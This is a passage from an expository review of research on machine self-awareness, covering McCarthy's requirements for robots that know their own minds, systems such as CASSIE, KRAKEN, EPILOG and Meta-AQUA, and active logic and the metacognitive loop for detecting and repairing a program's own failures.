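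In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) looked for a self in a robot that had no separate self-model. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, wiggle and bob in turn, and found a large group of artificial neurons that changed less than the rest when the behaviour changed. The split was much weaker in robots that only practised walking. When a robot learned a new behaviour, freezing this group interfered less than freezing an equally large group of other neurons, but damaging it did more harm.

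Jhunjhunwala and colleagues called the group of neurons a "self" because they thought the robot was the only thing that all its tasks had in common. But gravity and the floor were also the same in every task, so the neurons may encode facts about the world as well as the body. The researchers did not claim that the robot was conscious or could reflect on itself.

The 2006 robot came closest to knowing something about its own beliefs. It could not check its self-models against its real shape, but it could measure how much they disagreed with one another. Bongard and colleagues found that models that disagreed more tended to have larger errors. The correlation was only 0.43, so disagreement gave the robot a rough measure of the models' accuracy, which it used only to choose its next movement.

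## McCarthy's list for a conscious robot and the 2004 DARPA workshop

The robots in the last section modelled their own bodies but little else about themselves. McCarthy had been working since the 1980s on what a robot would need to know about its own beliefs, goals and reasoning.

In a short draft, *If consciousness didn't exist, we'd have to invent it* (1985), McCarthy argued that a robot needs something like consciousness to succeed among people. He began with three requirements. First, the robot has to identify its body as a material object, so that it can apply what it knows about objects in general to its body. Second, it needs beliefs about its own wants, intentions and knowledge in the same internal language it uses for those of others. If a delivery robot sees a courier waste ten minutes because she believed an old notice, it can then conclude that it would lose ten minutes too if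 it believed the notice. Third, it has to observe its own mental state directly, or it can't learn from its own experience.

McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, expanded this into a much longer list. He asked what a robot needs to know about its own mental processes to do the jobs people will give it, and answered that it needs to know "quite a lot."

McCarthy kept revising the paper until July 2002. In the revised version, information is conscious if the program can observe it, and observing it gives the program further conscious knowledge. Suppose a delivery robot's steering routine relies on a stored number for how slippery the floor is. This information is unconscious if only the steering routine can use it, but conscious if the robot can also observe the number and conclude, "I have been assuming that the floor is dry."

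### What a robot should know about its own mind

McCarthy gave most of the list in two shorter pieces. One was his 1995 review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, who thought AI researchers had no idea how to give a computer awareness or understanding. The other, *Todd Moody's Zombies* (McCarthy, 1997), was a reply to the philosopher Todd Moody, who had written about zombies, imaginary creatures that behave like people but have no conscious experience. McCarthy argued that a zombie could not behave like a person without much the same self-knowledge.

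Two of the requirements on McCarthy's list appeared in earlier sections. The robot should observe its body and internal variables such as its power supply, and it should be able to tell that it doesn't know something, such as a telephone number.

The robot should keep a journal of physical and intellectual events. Many machines already log what they do, so the intellectual events are the important part. A log of movements would show that the delivery robot drove to a locked door at eleven. A journal would also show that the robot believed at the time that the door was open, which it needs to know to avoid repeating the mistake.

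McCarthy wrote that a conscious robot should observe its goals and form sentences about them. Many programs keep a stack of subgoals, such as "deliver the parcel to room 304", "get to the third floor" and "call the lift", and work on whichever is on top. McCarthy wrote that such a stack is not enough unless it is "observable and not merely obeyable". A robot that can observe its stack could reason, "I am calling the lift only because of the parcel for room 304. Ana has just collected that parcel, so I can stop."

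Observing its intentions would let the robot ignore possibilities that no longer matter. If it intends to stay on the ground floor until two o'clock, it doesn't need to consider whether the lift is free. Intentions can also bring new possibilities to mind. In his 2004 notes, McCarthy wrote that if he intended to drive via Pensacola, Florida, he would think about visiting his colleague Pat Hayes.

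The robot should know how it reached each of its beliefs. Most of its important beliefs will come from nonmonotonic reasoning, so they may turn out to be wrong. McCarthy wanted each belief to have a pedigree, a record of the beliefs it came from, so that the robot could revise it if one of those changed. Programs called reason maintenance systems already kept such records, and Doyle had planned something similar for SEAN. But the records in those systems were not sentences that the program could reason with. Such a system can drop a belief that came from an old notice, but it can't conclude that three of its mistakes this week came from old notices and that it should therefore start checking the dates.

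McCarthy also wanted the robot to answer the question "Why don't I believe p?" This is harder than "Why do I believe p?", because a belief the robot never formed has no pedigree. Suppose someone asks the robot why it didn't realize the third floor was closed. Perhaps nobody told it, or somebody did but the robot had stopped trusting that person, or the closure followed from two facts it had never combined. To answer, the robot has to consider the ways it could have reached the belief and work out where each one failed. Neither of McCarthy's two pieces describes a method for doing this.

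The most abstract requirement is that the robot be able to treat its entire mental state up to the present as a single object. McCarthy called such an object a context, and wrote c : p for "p is true in context c". Suppose the robot discovers at noon that its clock has been an hour slow all morning. If it can refer to everything it believed that morning as a context, it can apply one rule that adds an hour to the time of every event in that context, instead of correcting its beliefs one at a time.

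Finally, the robot should know which goals it can currently achieve and what its choices are. The delivery robot might know that it can wait for the lift or ask Ana to carry the parcel, but can't take the stairs. McCarthy claimed that a robot would have free will if it understood its own choices.

McCarthy thought that these requirements together amounted to "a substantial fraction of human consciousness", though robots would not need human emotions. He admitted that his remarks were somewhat speculative, and that critics such as Penrose had inspired them more than any existing program had. He observed his own mind and then asked whether a program could use what he found. That is a reasonable way to get ideas, but it does not show that a robot needs every item on the list. For example, a programmer could have fixed the slow clock by adding an hour to every stored time.

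### Mental situations

McCarthy wrote facts of this kind in logic by adapting the situation calculus, which he and Hayes had described in 1969. It represents a changing world as a series of situations, with actions and other events leading from one to the next. A fluent is anything that can differ between situations, such as whether a door is locked.

In the 2004 notes, McCarthy proposed doing the same for minds. A mental situation has fluents such as being hungry or intending to go home, and the agent is aware of those it can observe. He preferred to write Holds(Hungry, s), meaning "Hungry holds in situation s", instead of the simpler Hungry(s). The longer form makes Hungry an object the agent can reason about, so the agent can compare hunger with thirst or boredom.

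McCarthy suggested choosing fluents that the agent can observe, that last for some time, and that form a system with other fluents. Intentions meet all three criteria. People can observe their intentions but not the detailed state of their brains. An intention to retire to Florida at 65 may last for decades, while the underlying brain state changes constantly.

Mental actions, such as deciding, remembering, ignoring something and dropping an intention, change the mental situation. McCarthy's best example is postponing a goal. Suppose a program has to colour a map of the United States with four colours so that no two neighbouring states match. If it colours the states in a bad order, it may get stuck and have to undo some of its work. But California has only three neighbours, so whatever colours they get, a fourth will be left for California. The program can therefore leave California until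 last. With California set aside, Arizona has only three remaining neighbours, so the program can postpone Arizona too. It can continue like this until it has postponed every state, then colour them in reverse order without undoing anything.

Postponing California changes the program's goals, not the map, and to do it the program must detect something about its own task.

McCarthy also wrote a formula in which awareness leads to an action. Pat is driving to work out of habit, without thinking about it. He becomes aware that he needs cigarettes and that he is about to pass a shop that sells them. Under the formula, Pat stops at the shop if he is aware of the drive, the need and the shop. If he needed cigarettes but wasn't aware of it, the formula would not apply. McCarthy warned that his way of writing "aware" might need repair. In slides from August 2004, he gave a similar example for a machine.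 A self-driving car called AutoCar1 is taking John home when it becomes aware that it is low on hydrogen. It is always aware that it must ask its passenger before stopping for fuel, so it asks.

### The two low-battery formulas

McCarthy's 2004 notes also contain two formulas about whether a machine would notice a low battery. The first is:

Knows(Machine, (∀s′)(LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

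The symbol ∀s′ means "for every situation s′". In English, the formula states that in situation s, the machine knows that whenever its battery is low, it will be aware of this. The second formula adds one symbol, ¬, for "not":

Knows(Machine, ¬(∀s′)(LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

Now the machine knows that it could have a low battery and not be aware of it, perhaps because a sensor is broken.

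The formula's meaning depends on where ¬ appears. If ¬ came before "Knows", the formula would mean only that the machine lacks the knowledge described in the first formula. If it came just before "Aware", the machine would know that it never notices a low battery.

A robot with the knowledge in the first formula can reason as Moore did about his older brother. If its battery were low, the robot would be aware of that. It isn't aware of a low battery, so the battery isn't low. A robot with the knowledge in the second formula can't draw this conclusion, so it should find out some other way, such as by counting the hours since it last charged.

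The first formula also covers a simple case of predicting one's own future beliefs, since s′ can be a future situation. In the morning, the robot can conclude that if its battery runs low in the afternoon, it will know, so it doesn't need to plan any checks. McCarthy expected sentences of the form "If X happens, I will be aware of Y" to be quite useful, but he saw little use in sentences like "I am aware that I am aware".

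The formulas represent this knowledge but do not specify how the machine gets it. An engineer could supply it, or the robot could learn from its journal how often it had failed to notice a low battery.

### Watching a program while it runs

McCarthy wished that the theorem prover SNARK would notice that it kept proving equivalent lemmas. He did not write a formula for this, but he sketched how one program might notice it about another. In the sketch, a reasoning program, T, uses a specialized theorem prover, T1, written by somebody else. T checks the intermediate results that T1 has produced so far. If too many are redundant, T restarts T1 from a different starting point and prevents it from generating sentences of a certain form.

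It can be hard to tell that results are redundant. Suppose T1 proves these three lemmas:

1. The door is locked or the lift is broken.
2. The lift is broken or the door is locked.
3. If the door is not locked, the lift is broken.

All three lemmas are equivalent, but a program that looked only for identical sentences would miss this. T has to check whether the lemmas imply one another. That is easy for these three, but no procedure can decide it for every pair of sentences in a logic expressive enough for mathematics. T could still catch common cases, such as lemmas that differ only in word order.

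McCarthy thought this example fell short of Pat's sudden realization that he needed cigarettes. It is also debatable whether the example involves self-awareness at all. If T and T1 are parts of one system, the system is examining its own reasoning, but if they are separate programs, T is only examining another program. McCarthy pointed out that a person's boundary is the skin, while the boundary of a computer system may be somewhat arbitrary.

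McCarthy thought that the main technical requirement for a program to keep track of its ongoing activity was a clock interrupt, a regular signal that makes the computer pause one program and run another. A higher-level program could then inspect a driving program every second, say, and change what it was doing. Clock interrupts have been standard on computers since the 1960s, but McCarthy thought programming languages would need new facilities, though nobody yet knew what kind. He expected that programs would have to be able to treat programs as data, as they can in Lisp.

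### The 2004 workshop

McCarthy and Vinay Chaudhri of SRI chaired the DARPA workshop on self-aware computer systems, held in Washington on 27 and 28 April 2004. The researchers there wanted to know what a self-aware system could do that others could not. In their report, Amir and colleagues answered with a comparison from McCarthy's paper. A fish can't review its past swimming while it rests in order to swim better next time, take swimming lessons from a more experienced fish, or think about how to design a fish better suited to certain conditions. A self-aware swimming robot could do all three.

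The three abilities don't all require the same amount of self-awareness. The four-legged robot of 2006 developed new ways of walking in simulation between movements, which is close to the first ability, but it could not reason about itself in general terms. The second ability requires more, because a robot that hears "You turn too late" has to connect "you" with itself and "turn too late" with something in its record of what it did.

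According to the workshop report, no existing system was self-aware enough to know when to say, "When I said X, I meant Y". But some systems had parts of what was needed. The three examples were CASSIE, KRAKEN and a group of programs from the University of Maryland that used a method called the metacognitive loop to detect and repair their own failures.

### CASSIE

CASSIE was a robot at the University at Buffalo that people could talk to in English. Stuart Shapiro, who led the project, reproduced a conversation with it in his statement for the workshop, *Interests and Background Relevant to Self-Aware Computer Systems* (Shapiro, 2004). In a room with several people and robots, Shapiro told CASSIE that someone called John had gone to the green robot. He then sent CASSIE to the green robot and on to a man called Bill. When Bill asked who had gone to the green robot, CASSIE replied, "John went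 to the green robot and I went to the green robot."

CASSIE believed the fact about John because Shapiro had told it. The lower-level software that controlled CASSIE's body added beliefs about its actions to its memory as it carried them out. All of CASSIE's beliefs about itself used the same internal term for CASSIE, so it could combine them with each other and with its beliefs about John.

To use words like "I", "you" and "now" correctly, CASSIE kept three registers, memory locations that hold one item each. One held the term for CASSIE, another the term for whoever it was talking to, and the third the current time. Whenever CASSIE began a new action, the program created a new time, put it in the third register, and recorded that it came after the earlier ones. This series of times was the basis of CASSIE's memory of events. CASSIE could therefore tell Bill that it *had talked* to Shapiro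 and *was talking* to Bill.

This is the part of McCarthy's journal that concerns physical events, and CASSIE used it in conversation, but it didn't always select only the relevant entries. When Shapiro asked CASSIE where it was, it listed every place it had been near, ending with its current position.

One later version could also hear its own speech. Without this, it might have started the next action before it had finished speaking, because its reasoning ran on one computer and its speech and movement on others.

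### KRAKEN

Cycorp's KRAKEN asked people questions so it could add their answers to Cyc, a very large collection of common-sense facts. According to the workshop report, early versions of KRAKEN had no representation of their goals, so they couldn't decide whether a question was the best one to ask. They hardly distinguished the current conversation from their general knowledge, so they couldn't relate a question to what had come before. They also couldn't recognize that their questions might be annoying, because KRAKEN "did not really know what its questions are".

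Cycorp responded by representing KRAKEN within its own collection of facts. The system began to record what the user typed, how it interpreted the input, and what it told the user. Because the record was in the same formal language as the rest of Cyc, KRAKEN could reason about it. In 2004, Cycorp had only begun working towards using the record to plan conversations.

KRAKEN is better evidence than CASSIE for McCarthy's list, because Cycorp added self-knowledge to fix problems it had run into. The workshop report doesn't measure how much the record improved the system.

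### Challenge problems

The workshop report proposed several tasks to drive research and measure progress. In one, which tests finding experts, someone asks whether any team in DARPA's race for driverless vehicles used radar to identify landmarks. The system concludes that it doesn't know, so it should find someone who does, and that the roboticist Sebastian Thrun may know the answer or whom to ask. Other tasks were holding a long conversation, tutoring a student, and planning with information from websites that refer to other websites.

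There were also two games, one of which was Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which the players see only their own pieces. A referee, who sees both sets, tells them when a move is illegal, when a piece is captured, and from which direction a king is in check. Suppose White tries to move a rook along a row that looks empty and the referee rejects the move. White can conclude that a black piece is in the way, or that the move would have exposed the white king. Black hears that White tried something illegal but not what it was, and White knows this. A player therefore has to keep track of what each player doesn't know. Amir and colleagues hoped that Kriegspiel would help research on reasoning about knowledge as ordinary chess had helped early AI.

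The second game was poker, where bluffing makes sense if your opponents are undecided about your cards, but not if they are certain. According to the workshop report, success depends on how explicitly a system can represent its beliefs about its opponents' beliefs about its own beliefs. But in 2017, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player Texas Hold'em without using sentences about what anyone believed. It relied mainly on calculating a strategy that opponents would find hard to exploit.

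Games like these test whether a program plays well, which it may do without explicit self-awareness. Finding an expert is a better test, at least if the system has to explain why it is asking someone else. The workshop ended without choosing a single challenge problem, and Amir and colleagues wrote that choosing one would need more work.

### Schubert's requirements

Schubert wanted to know what language a robot would need for its self-model. In his 2005 paper, he listed things a future robot might say about itself and asked what it would take to represent each one.

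Standard logic has "and", "not", "all" and "some", but it lacks "most" and "probably", so it can't express "Most of my programs are probably bug-free". It also has trouble describing a robot that entertains children with a fake light saber and a fake phaser. It treats the meaning of a word like "phaser" as the set of things the word applies to. Because there are no real phasers or light sabers, both words apply to nothing, and standard logic can't distinguish a fake phaser from a fake light saber.

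The robot should be able to refer to events and situations, including those in which something is missing. One of Schubert's imaginary robots explains that its developers ran out of money, and that "this situation" lasted two years and delayed its first field trials. The robot should also be able to represent its own habits. Another imaginary robot rarely understands jokes, and concludes that it probably won't understand the one somebody insists on telling it. It predicts its own future mental state from its past.

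In his slides, McCarthy had pointed out a more technical problem with telephone numbers. A robot can't simply write "I don't know Telephone(Mike)", because logic allows it to replace a term with anything equal to it. If Mike's number is 4417, the robot could infer "I don't know 4417", which makes no sense. McCarthy's solution was to use separate terms for things and for concepts of things, so that the robot's statement is about the concept of Mike's number and not the number itself.

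Schubert noticed that a robot can also claim to know a number too easily. Suppose it has heard that Bill has the easiest telephone number in town, but not what that number is. In ordinary logic, it can infer that there is some x such that it knows Bill's number to be x, although it can't call Bill. Schubert's version requires an actual sequence of digits:

(∃subst x) Know(ME, has-phone-number(Bill, 'x'))

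This means that there is an expression you can substitute for x such that the robot knows Bill's number to be exactly that expression. The quotation marks show that the formula is about the expression itself. The expression can be "123-4567" but not a description such as "the easiest phone number".

A robot that offers to tell you what Bill looks like has to know which of its beliefs are about his appearance. Schubert showed how it could work this out. "Dark" is a colour word, so "Bill's hair is dark" is about the appearance of Bill's hair, and anything about the appearance of his hair is also about his appearance.

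Finally, the robot should be able to summarize its experiences. Schubert imagined a robot that hears a long account of how people developed it and replies that its development was evidently a struggle, with many small advances and setbacks. He found it puzzling how people produce such summaries, and thought no system could be fully self-aware in the human sense without this ability. The delivery robot also needs it to detect that it keeps trying the same failed plan.

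### What EPILOG said about itself

Aaron Kaplan built a small demonstration of explicit self-awareness using EPILOG, a reasoning program from Schubert's group at the University of Rochester. Users had to type questions in logical notation, such as `(wh x (you able x))` for "What are you able to do?"

EPILOG inferred its answers rather than following a script. At the start of a session, it automatically added the belief that a human user had begun a conversation with it. It also had a rule that conversations go both ways, so it inferred that it was conversing with the user, and it gave this answer when the user asked what it was doing. When the user asked what it knew about them, its reply included the fact that they had just asked this question. It denied being human, and when the user asked whether it *believed* that it was not human, it answered yes.

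The user then asked what EPILOG could do. It replied that it could converse with humans and help them solve transportation problems. The second claim was false. Schubert explained that he and Kaplan had given EPILOG a sentence saying so only to show that it could use such information to answer questions about its abilities.

EPILOG's answer about what it was doing was more trustworthy than its belief about transportation, because an event in the conversation had caused it. The belief about transportation came from EPILOG's makers, and nothing in the program checked that belief against what the program could do. EPILOG could have checked by looking for a procedure that solves transportation problems, or by trying to solve one. It met the main conditions for explicit self-awareness because it could use its self-model in general reasoning and communicate what the model contained, but it had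 no way to correct the model.

Schubert also acknowledged that the program only reacted to questions, showed no interest or initiative, and seemed "utterly bland and lifeless". He thought a self-aware system would need a "life plan" that it constantly revised and carried out, with the next few steps worked out in detail and the later ones only roughly.

### Self-aware computing

Engineers who manage large computer systems also use the term "self-aware", usually with more modest aims. In *A Survey of Self-Awareness and Its Application in Computing Systems*, Lewis, Chandra and colleagues call a part of a system self-aware if it has information about its internal state and knows enough about its surroundings to determine how other parts perceive it. A record of its history and knowledge of the likely effects of its actions are optional. One example is a network of cameras that track people or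 objects. Each camera estimates how well it is tracking and decides when to hand over an object to another camera, without being told where the others are. Another example is a radio that monitors its own performance and negotiates better settings with other radios. Most of these systems only do self-monitoring in the workshop's sense, since they don't need to reason about themselves in general terms.

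### How much of the list people built

By 2005, people had built parts of several items on McCarthy's list, usually in small demonstrations. The journal was the most developed. CASSIE could report its past actions, and KRAKEN kept a record of its conversations and could reason about it.

Programs could do a little of what McCarthy wanted for beliefs. When EPILOG denied being human, it gave the reason that it was a computer system, which is a start on answering "Why do I believe p?" Kaplan had also given EPILOG a way to treat a set of beliefs as a context, but it was meant for working out what other agents would believe. None of the three programs answered "Why don't I believe p?" or treated its own past mental state as an object.

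There was less progress on goals and choices. Early versions of KRAKEN had no goals they could examine. EPILOG could list its abilities, but one of the two it listed did not exist.

The workshop report concluded that nobody yet had a general theory or architecture for self-aware systems. The programs showed that a self-model in logic can work if the subject is narrow and somebody supplies the facts. They are weak evidence that self-awareness makes a system more capable, because the demonstrations didn't compare the same program with and without a self-model.

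In July 2025, as *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem* reports, Schubert asked Google's language model Gemini questions much like those Kaplan had asked EPILOG. Gemini gave correct answers about what it was, who had trained it, what it could do and how it could search the web. Schubert concluded that it had considerable "objective self-awareness", meaning that it could accurately describe itself as an object, as one of its developers might, but he did not think this showed human-like consciousness.

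Gemini could discuss far more subjects than EPILOG and could do so in ordinary English. But Schubert attributed Gemini's knowledge of what it was and how it worked to deliberate engineering, including further training and written instructions. Much of Gemini's self-description therefore came from its developers, as did EPILOG's claim about transportation problems, and it was accurate because the developers had supplied accurate information.

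## Noticing that one's own reasoning has gone wrong: active logic and the metacognitive loop

EPILOG believed that it could solve transportation problems, but the program did not compare this belief with what it could actually do. Don Perlis, Michael Anderson and their colleagues at the University of Maryland built programs that do make such comparisons.

*Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005) aims to overcome brittleness, the tendency of programs to fail completely when something happens that their designers did not foresee. One example is a driverless vehicle in DARPA's Grand Challenge race that ran into a fence its sensors couldn't detect. Because it registered no obstacle, it kept trying to drive forward. Another is a satellite that obeyed a command to turn and look at something away from Earth. Nobody had told it to turn back, and once it had turned,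 it could no longer receive commands.

To detect that something was wrong, the vehicle only needed to expect that driving forward would move it forward, and to check with its existing sensors whether it had moved.

### Reasoning one step at a time

In ordinary logic, everything that follows from a set of premises is settled at once. In *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) proposed a logic for reasoners that need time to think. The Maryland group later developed it into active logic. The reasoner applies its rules to the beliefs it has at one step, and the conclusions appear at the next. It also has a belief about the number of the current step, written Now(t), which it replaces with Now(t + 1) at the next step. The University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* suggests thinking of a step as about a tenth of a second.

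This helps with deadlines. A delivery robot that has to leave at 11:45 can believe "If it is 11:45, go", and the belief takes effect at that time. The robot can also conclude that it has no time left to finish a plan. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis had in mind the problem of Dudley, who must save Nell from an oncoming train and has less time to act the longer he plans.

Active logic also makes ignorance easy to detect. Moore's ideal reasoner has to know everything that follows from its beliefs before it can conclude that it doesn't believe p. An active-logic program looks for p among its current beliefs and, if p isn't there, records at the next step that it didn't believe p the step before. It can't conclude that it doesn't believe p now, because another rule may have produced p during that step. To keep the number of these records finite, the program makes them only for sentences that already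 occur as parts of its beliefs.

### A contradiction and a recovery

A robot with contradictory beliefs can use ordinary logic to infer any telephone number it likes for Ana. Active logic has a rule that records the contradiction instead:

```
t:      p, ¬p
t + 1:  Contra(t, p, ¬p)
```

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis tried this on a version of Moore's older-brother problem in which another belief implied that he did have one. The delivery robot could get into the same situation. Let p be "the third floor is closed" and q be "the sign by the lift is red". The robot believes q and q → p. It also has a default rule, D: "If I did not believe p one step ago, then ¬p", because somebody would have told it about a closure.

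| Step | New beliefs | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | q, q → p, D | What the robot starts with |
| 2 | p; "I did not believe p at step 1" | q and q → p; a search of the beliefs at step 1 |
| 3 | ¬p | D and the record about step 1 |
| 4 | Contra(3, p, ¬p) | p and ¬p were both present at step 3 |
| 5 | p | q and q → p, used again |

(The table leaves out the clock and a few records that make no difference here.)

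The robot normally carries its beliefs over from one step to the next. After noting the contradiction at step 4, it carries over neither p nor ¬p. But it still believes that the sign is red and that a red sign means the floor is closed, so it derives p again. It can't derive ¬p again, because D applies only if the robot did not believe p one step earlier, and this time it did.

The recovery works because only one side of the contradiction still has support. If one courier tells the robot that the floor is closed, another says it is open, and the robot trusts both, dropping p and ¬p doesn't help because the robot immediately derives both again. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis acknowledged that the program then has to investigate the beliefs behind the contradiction, and left this for later work.

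In their version, false conclusions could still spread from a contradiction, though only one step at a time. In *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008) tightened the rules so that the reasoner can't infer q from p and p → q if it also believes ¬p. They proved that "from a contradiction, infer anything" is not a valid rule in their logic.

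*Alma/Carne* (Purang 2001) describes a program that marks contradictory beliefs p and ¬p, and everything it has derived from them, as "distrusted". It can still examine these beliefs but can't reason from them until it reinstates them. Purang added a method for contradictions that involve defaults, which are rules that usually hold, such as "birds fly". The program traces the contradiction back to the nearest defaults and withdraws them. Purang collected 93 test problems from other researchers' papers. The program solved 46 of them, about half, and could not solve 23. The reported success rate of 75 percent also counts another 23 that Purang did not try but was confident the program would have solved.

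Reason maintenance systems also recover from contradictions, but in a separate process while the main reasoner waits. The Maryland researchers objected that resolving a contradiction takes the same knowledge as any other reasoning. For example, the robot has to know something about signs to decide whether to trust a red one. In active logic, the reasoner examines its own earlier steps within a single stream of reasoning, so it doesn't need a tower of interpreters like 3-Lisp's.

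The logic detects only direct contradictions, where a sentence and its negation are both present. The robot could believe for years that all red signs are current and that the red sign in the basement dates from 1998, without noticing the conflict. In *An Approach to Human-level Commonsense Reasoning*, Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues point out that no program can find every hidden inconsistency, and that no general method exists for choosing between p and ¬p. Sometimes neither belief is wrong, since "John is reading" and "John is wagging his tail" may refer to a person and a dog with the same name.

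### The metacognitive loop

Anderson and Perlis realized that a program could treat a failed expectation as a contradiction. In their example, someone waiting in a restaurant expects to see a friend at noon. At noon the expectation becomes the belief "I see my friend", which contradicts what the person observes when the friend isn't there.

They called their general method the metacognitive loop. It has three steps:

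1. **Note** that something has not gone as expected.
2. **Assess** the problem by comparing it with a list of known types, each of which has a list of possible responses.
3. **Guide** one of the responses into place, and keep checking whether it works.

The person in the restaurant might classify the problem as a missed appointment and call the friend. If a problem matches nothing on the list, the program can ask for help, try things at random, or give up and do something else. The program can also respond by changing itself, for instance by retraining the part that steers a robot.

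### A learner whose rewards change

*The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) tested the loop on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The program moved around an 8-by-8 grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners. Whenever it collected a reward, it started again from a random square.

The program used a standard method called Q-learning. For each square s and each move a, it stored a number Q(s, a), its estimate of how much reward the move would lead to. After every move, it updated the estimate:

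new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + 0.5 × (r + 0.9 × best Q in the next square − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward the program has just received. All the estimates begin at 0, so the first move to earn a reward of 10 gets a new estimate of 5. Moves that lead towards that square then gain value too, but less, because of the factor of 0.9. The program made the move with the highest estimate 95 percent of the time and a random move the other 5 percent.

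After 10,000 turns, the program had learned a good policy, meaning a choice of move for every square. On turn 10,001, the experimenters changed the rewards. They tested 22 different changes, running each one 20 times. The most drastic change swapped corner rewards of 10 and −10, and the mildest swapped corner rewards of 19 and 21. They scored the program by dividing its average reward per turn by the average for a perfect player.

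They measured the size of each change with a formula:

size = T/16 + 3V⁺ + V⁻

T is the number of squares from which the program should now head for the other corner, V⁺ is the number of penalties that have become rewards, and V⁻ is the number of rewards that have become penalties. V⁺ is multiplied by three because the program avoids a corner that used to carry a penalty, so it is slow to discover that the corner has improved. Swapping 10 and −10 gives 64/16 + 3 + 1 = 8, and swapping 19 and 21 gives 0.

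Standard Q-learning eventually adapts, because it never stops updating its estimates. But the larger the change, the worse it performed afterwards (a correlation of −0.85). Anderson and colleagues compared it with five versions that had some form of the loop. Each responded only after its expectations had failed three times.

| Version | What it monitored | Response | Score, all turns after the change | Score, last 2,000 turns |
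|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple | Size of each reward | Discard the policy and start again | 0.545 | not given |
| Sensitive | Also time between rewards and average reward | Discard the policy and start again | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | As sensitive | Make 80 percent of moves at random for 2,000 turns | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Decaying exploration | As sensitive | The same, but falling gradually from 80 to 5 percent | 0.526 | 0.66 |
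| Sophisticated | Much as sensitive | Start again or explore more, depending on how serious the problem seems | 0.567 | not given |

The sophisticated version gave each failed expectation between one and four points. If three failures added up to more than seven points, it discarded its policy. Otherwise, it explored more for a while. It then ignored further problems for 2,000 turns to give its solution time to work.

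It beat standard Q-learning by about 7 percent on average. The loop helped most after large changes, and even the simple version's advantage over standard Q-learning grew with the size of the change (a correlation of 0.79). After the mildest change, the simple version did worse than standard Q-learning for a while because it threw away a policy that was still good.

The ranking also depends on which turns are counted. Steady exploration had the lowest score over the whole period but the highest in the last 2,000 turns, because exploring lowered its score early on but gathered information that it used later. A longer experiment might have put it first. The researchers also designed the sophisticated version to fix faults they had seen in the simpler ones, then tested it on the same 22 changes. New kinds of change would have been a harder test.

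Most of these versions do little more than count to three, so they are only examples of self-monitoring. But they show that a program can benefit from checking its own performance even when it has no information about what has happened in the world.

### A program that asks what a word means

ALFRED, another of the Maryland systems, comes closer to explicit self-awareness. It takes English commands for moving trains. If a user types "Send the Metro to Boston", an earlier system replies only that it can't process the request. ALFRED detects that "Metro" is the problem, reports that it can't interpret the word, and prompts the user for its meaning. When the user explains that "Metro" is another name for the Metroliner, ALFRED sends the train.

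ALFRED represents a word separately from the thing the word refers to. It can therefore conclude that it knows how a word is spelled but nothing else about it, or that two words refer to the same train.

The group had already built a system that could detect when it had misunderstood a user. Suppose a user says "Send the Boston train to New York", the system sends one, and the user says "No, send the Boston train to New York". Taken literally, the reply rejects an action and then orders it again. An older system, TRAINS-96, would send the same train again. The Maryland system keeps a record of how it interpreted the first order, finds that it had to choose which train the user meant, and picks a different one. If there is no other train in Boston, it asks for the name.

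Anderson and Perlis support their claims for these systems with individual conversations like this one, which show what the method can do but not how often it works.

### Explaining the failure first

The metacognitive loop often responds to a problem without finding its cause. Michael Cox and Ashwin Ram's *Introspective Multistrategy Learning* (1999) describes a program, Meta-AQUA, that looks for the cause first. Meta-AQUA reads short stories and tries to explain the strange events in them.

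In one story, a police dog at an airport barks at a suitcase. Meta-AQUA's background knowledge is that dogs bark at living things that threaten them, so it guesses that the suitcase threatens the dog. The story then reveals that the dog had detected drugs.

Meta-AQUA keeps a record of how it arrived at each explanation. When an explanation turns out to be wrong, it compares the record with stored patterns of reasoning failure. In this case, it had too narrow an idea of what dogs bark at, and it had no explanation that involved drugs. It then sets itself learning goals, such as correcting its idea of what dogs bark at and learning to distinguish the two reasons for barking. Finally, it plans which learning methods to use and in what order, such as generalizing the new explanation before storing it.

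The program can trace its failure to think of drugs to a gap in its own knowledge, which is a partial answer to McCarthy's question "Why don't I believe p?"

Cox and Ram found that the full program did significantly better than a version that went straight from the diagnosis to the learning methods without setting goals. When they let the learning methods run in an arbitrary order, the program sometimes did worse than if it had learned nothing, because one method interfered with another. So a program has to choose the repair carefully as well as find its mistake. The Maryland experiment led to much the same conclusion.

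Meta-AQUA used its diagnosis of a failure to determine what to learn, which can't be determined from a count of failed expectations. But Cox and Ram had to supply the patterns of failure in advance, and the program read stories about only a narrow range of subjects.

### Who checks the monitor?

A monitor of this kind catches only mistakes that break an expectation. In the grid experiment, a program that has learned to avoid a corner may not find out for a long time that the corner now holds a reward, because its performance still matches its expectations. Similarly, a delivery robot that has always taken a slow route will expect slow deliveries, so its monitor won't flag the route as a problem.

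Anderson and colleagues admitted this, but still thought it better for a program to monitor itself than to monitor the world. The world is too large to model in full, and nobody can say in advance which changes will matter. The program is much smaller, and its designers know how to measure its performance. It can usually ignore changes in the world that don't affect that performance.

Someone still has to choose the right measurements. In the grid experiment, Anderson and Perlis found that average reward per turn was not very useful, while the time between rewards was extremely important. They also imagined a robot on Mars that classifies nearly every rock it finds as "unknown". Each classification is correct by the robot's own standards, so the robot will detect a problem only if it has an expectation about how often "unknown" should come up.

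The monitor can also raise false alarms. The sensitive version reacted to minor problems as well as to the change in rewards, and sometimes went through three or four policies in a single run. According to Anderson and colleagues, a loop improves performance if

D × V > F × I

where D is the number of real problems it detects, V is the average benefit of responding to one, F is the number of false alarms, and I is the average cost of each. Suppose a delivery robot detects four real problems in a month and saves 30 minutes each time, a total of 120 minutes. If each false alarm costs five minutes, the robot can afford 23 of them, but with 25 it would do better without the loop. This leaves out the time and memory that the loop itself uses.

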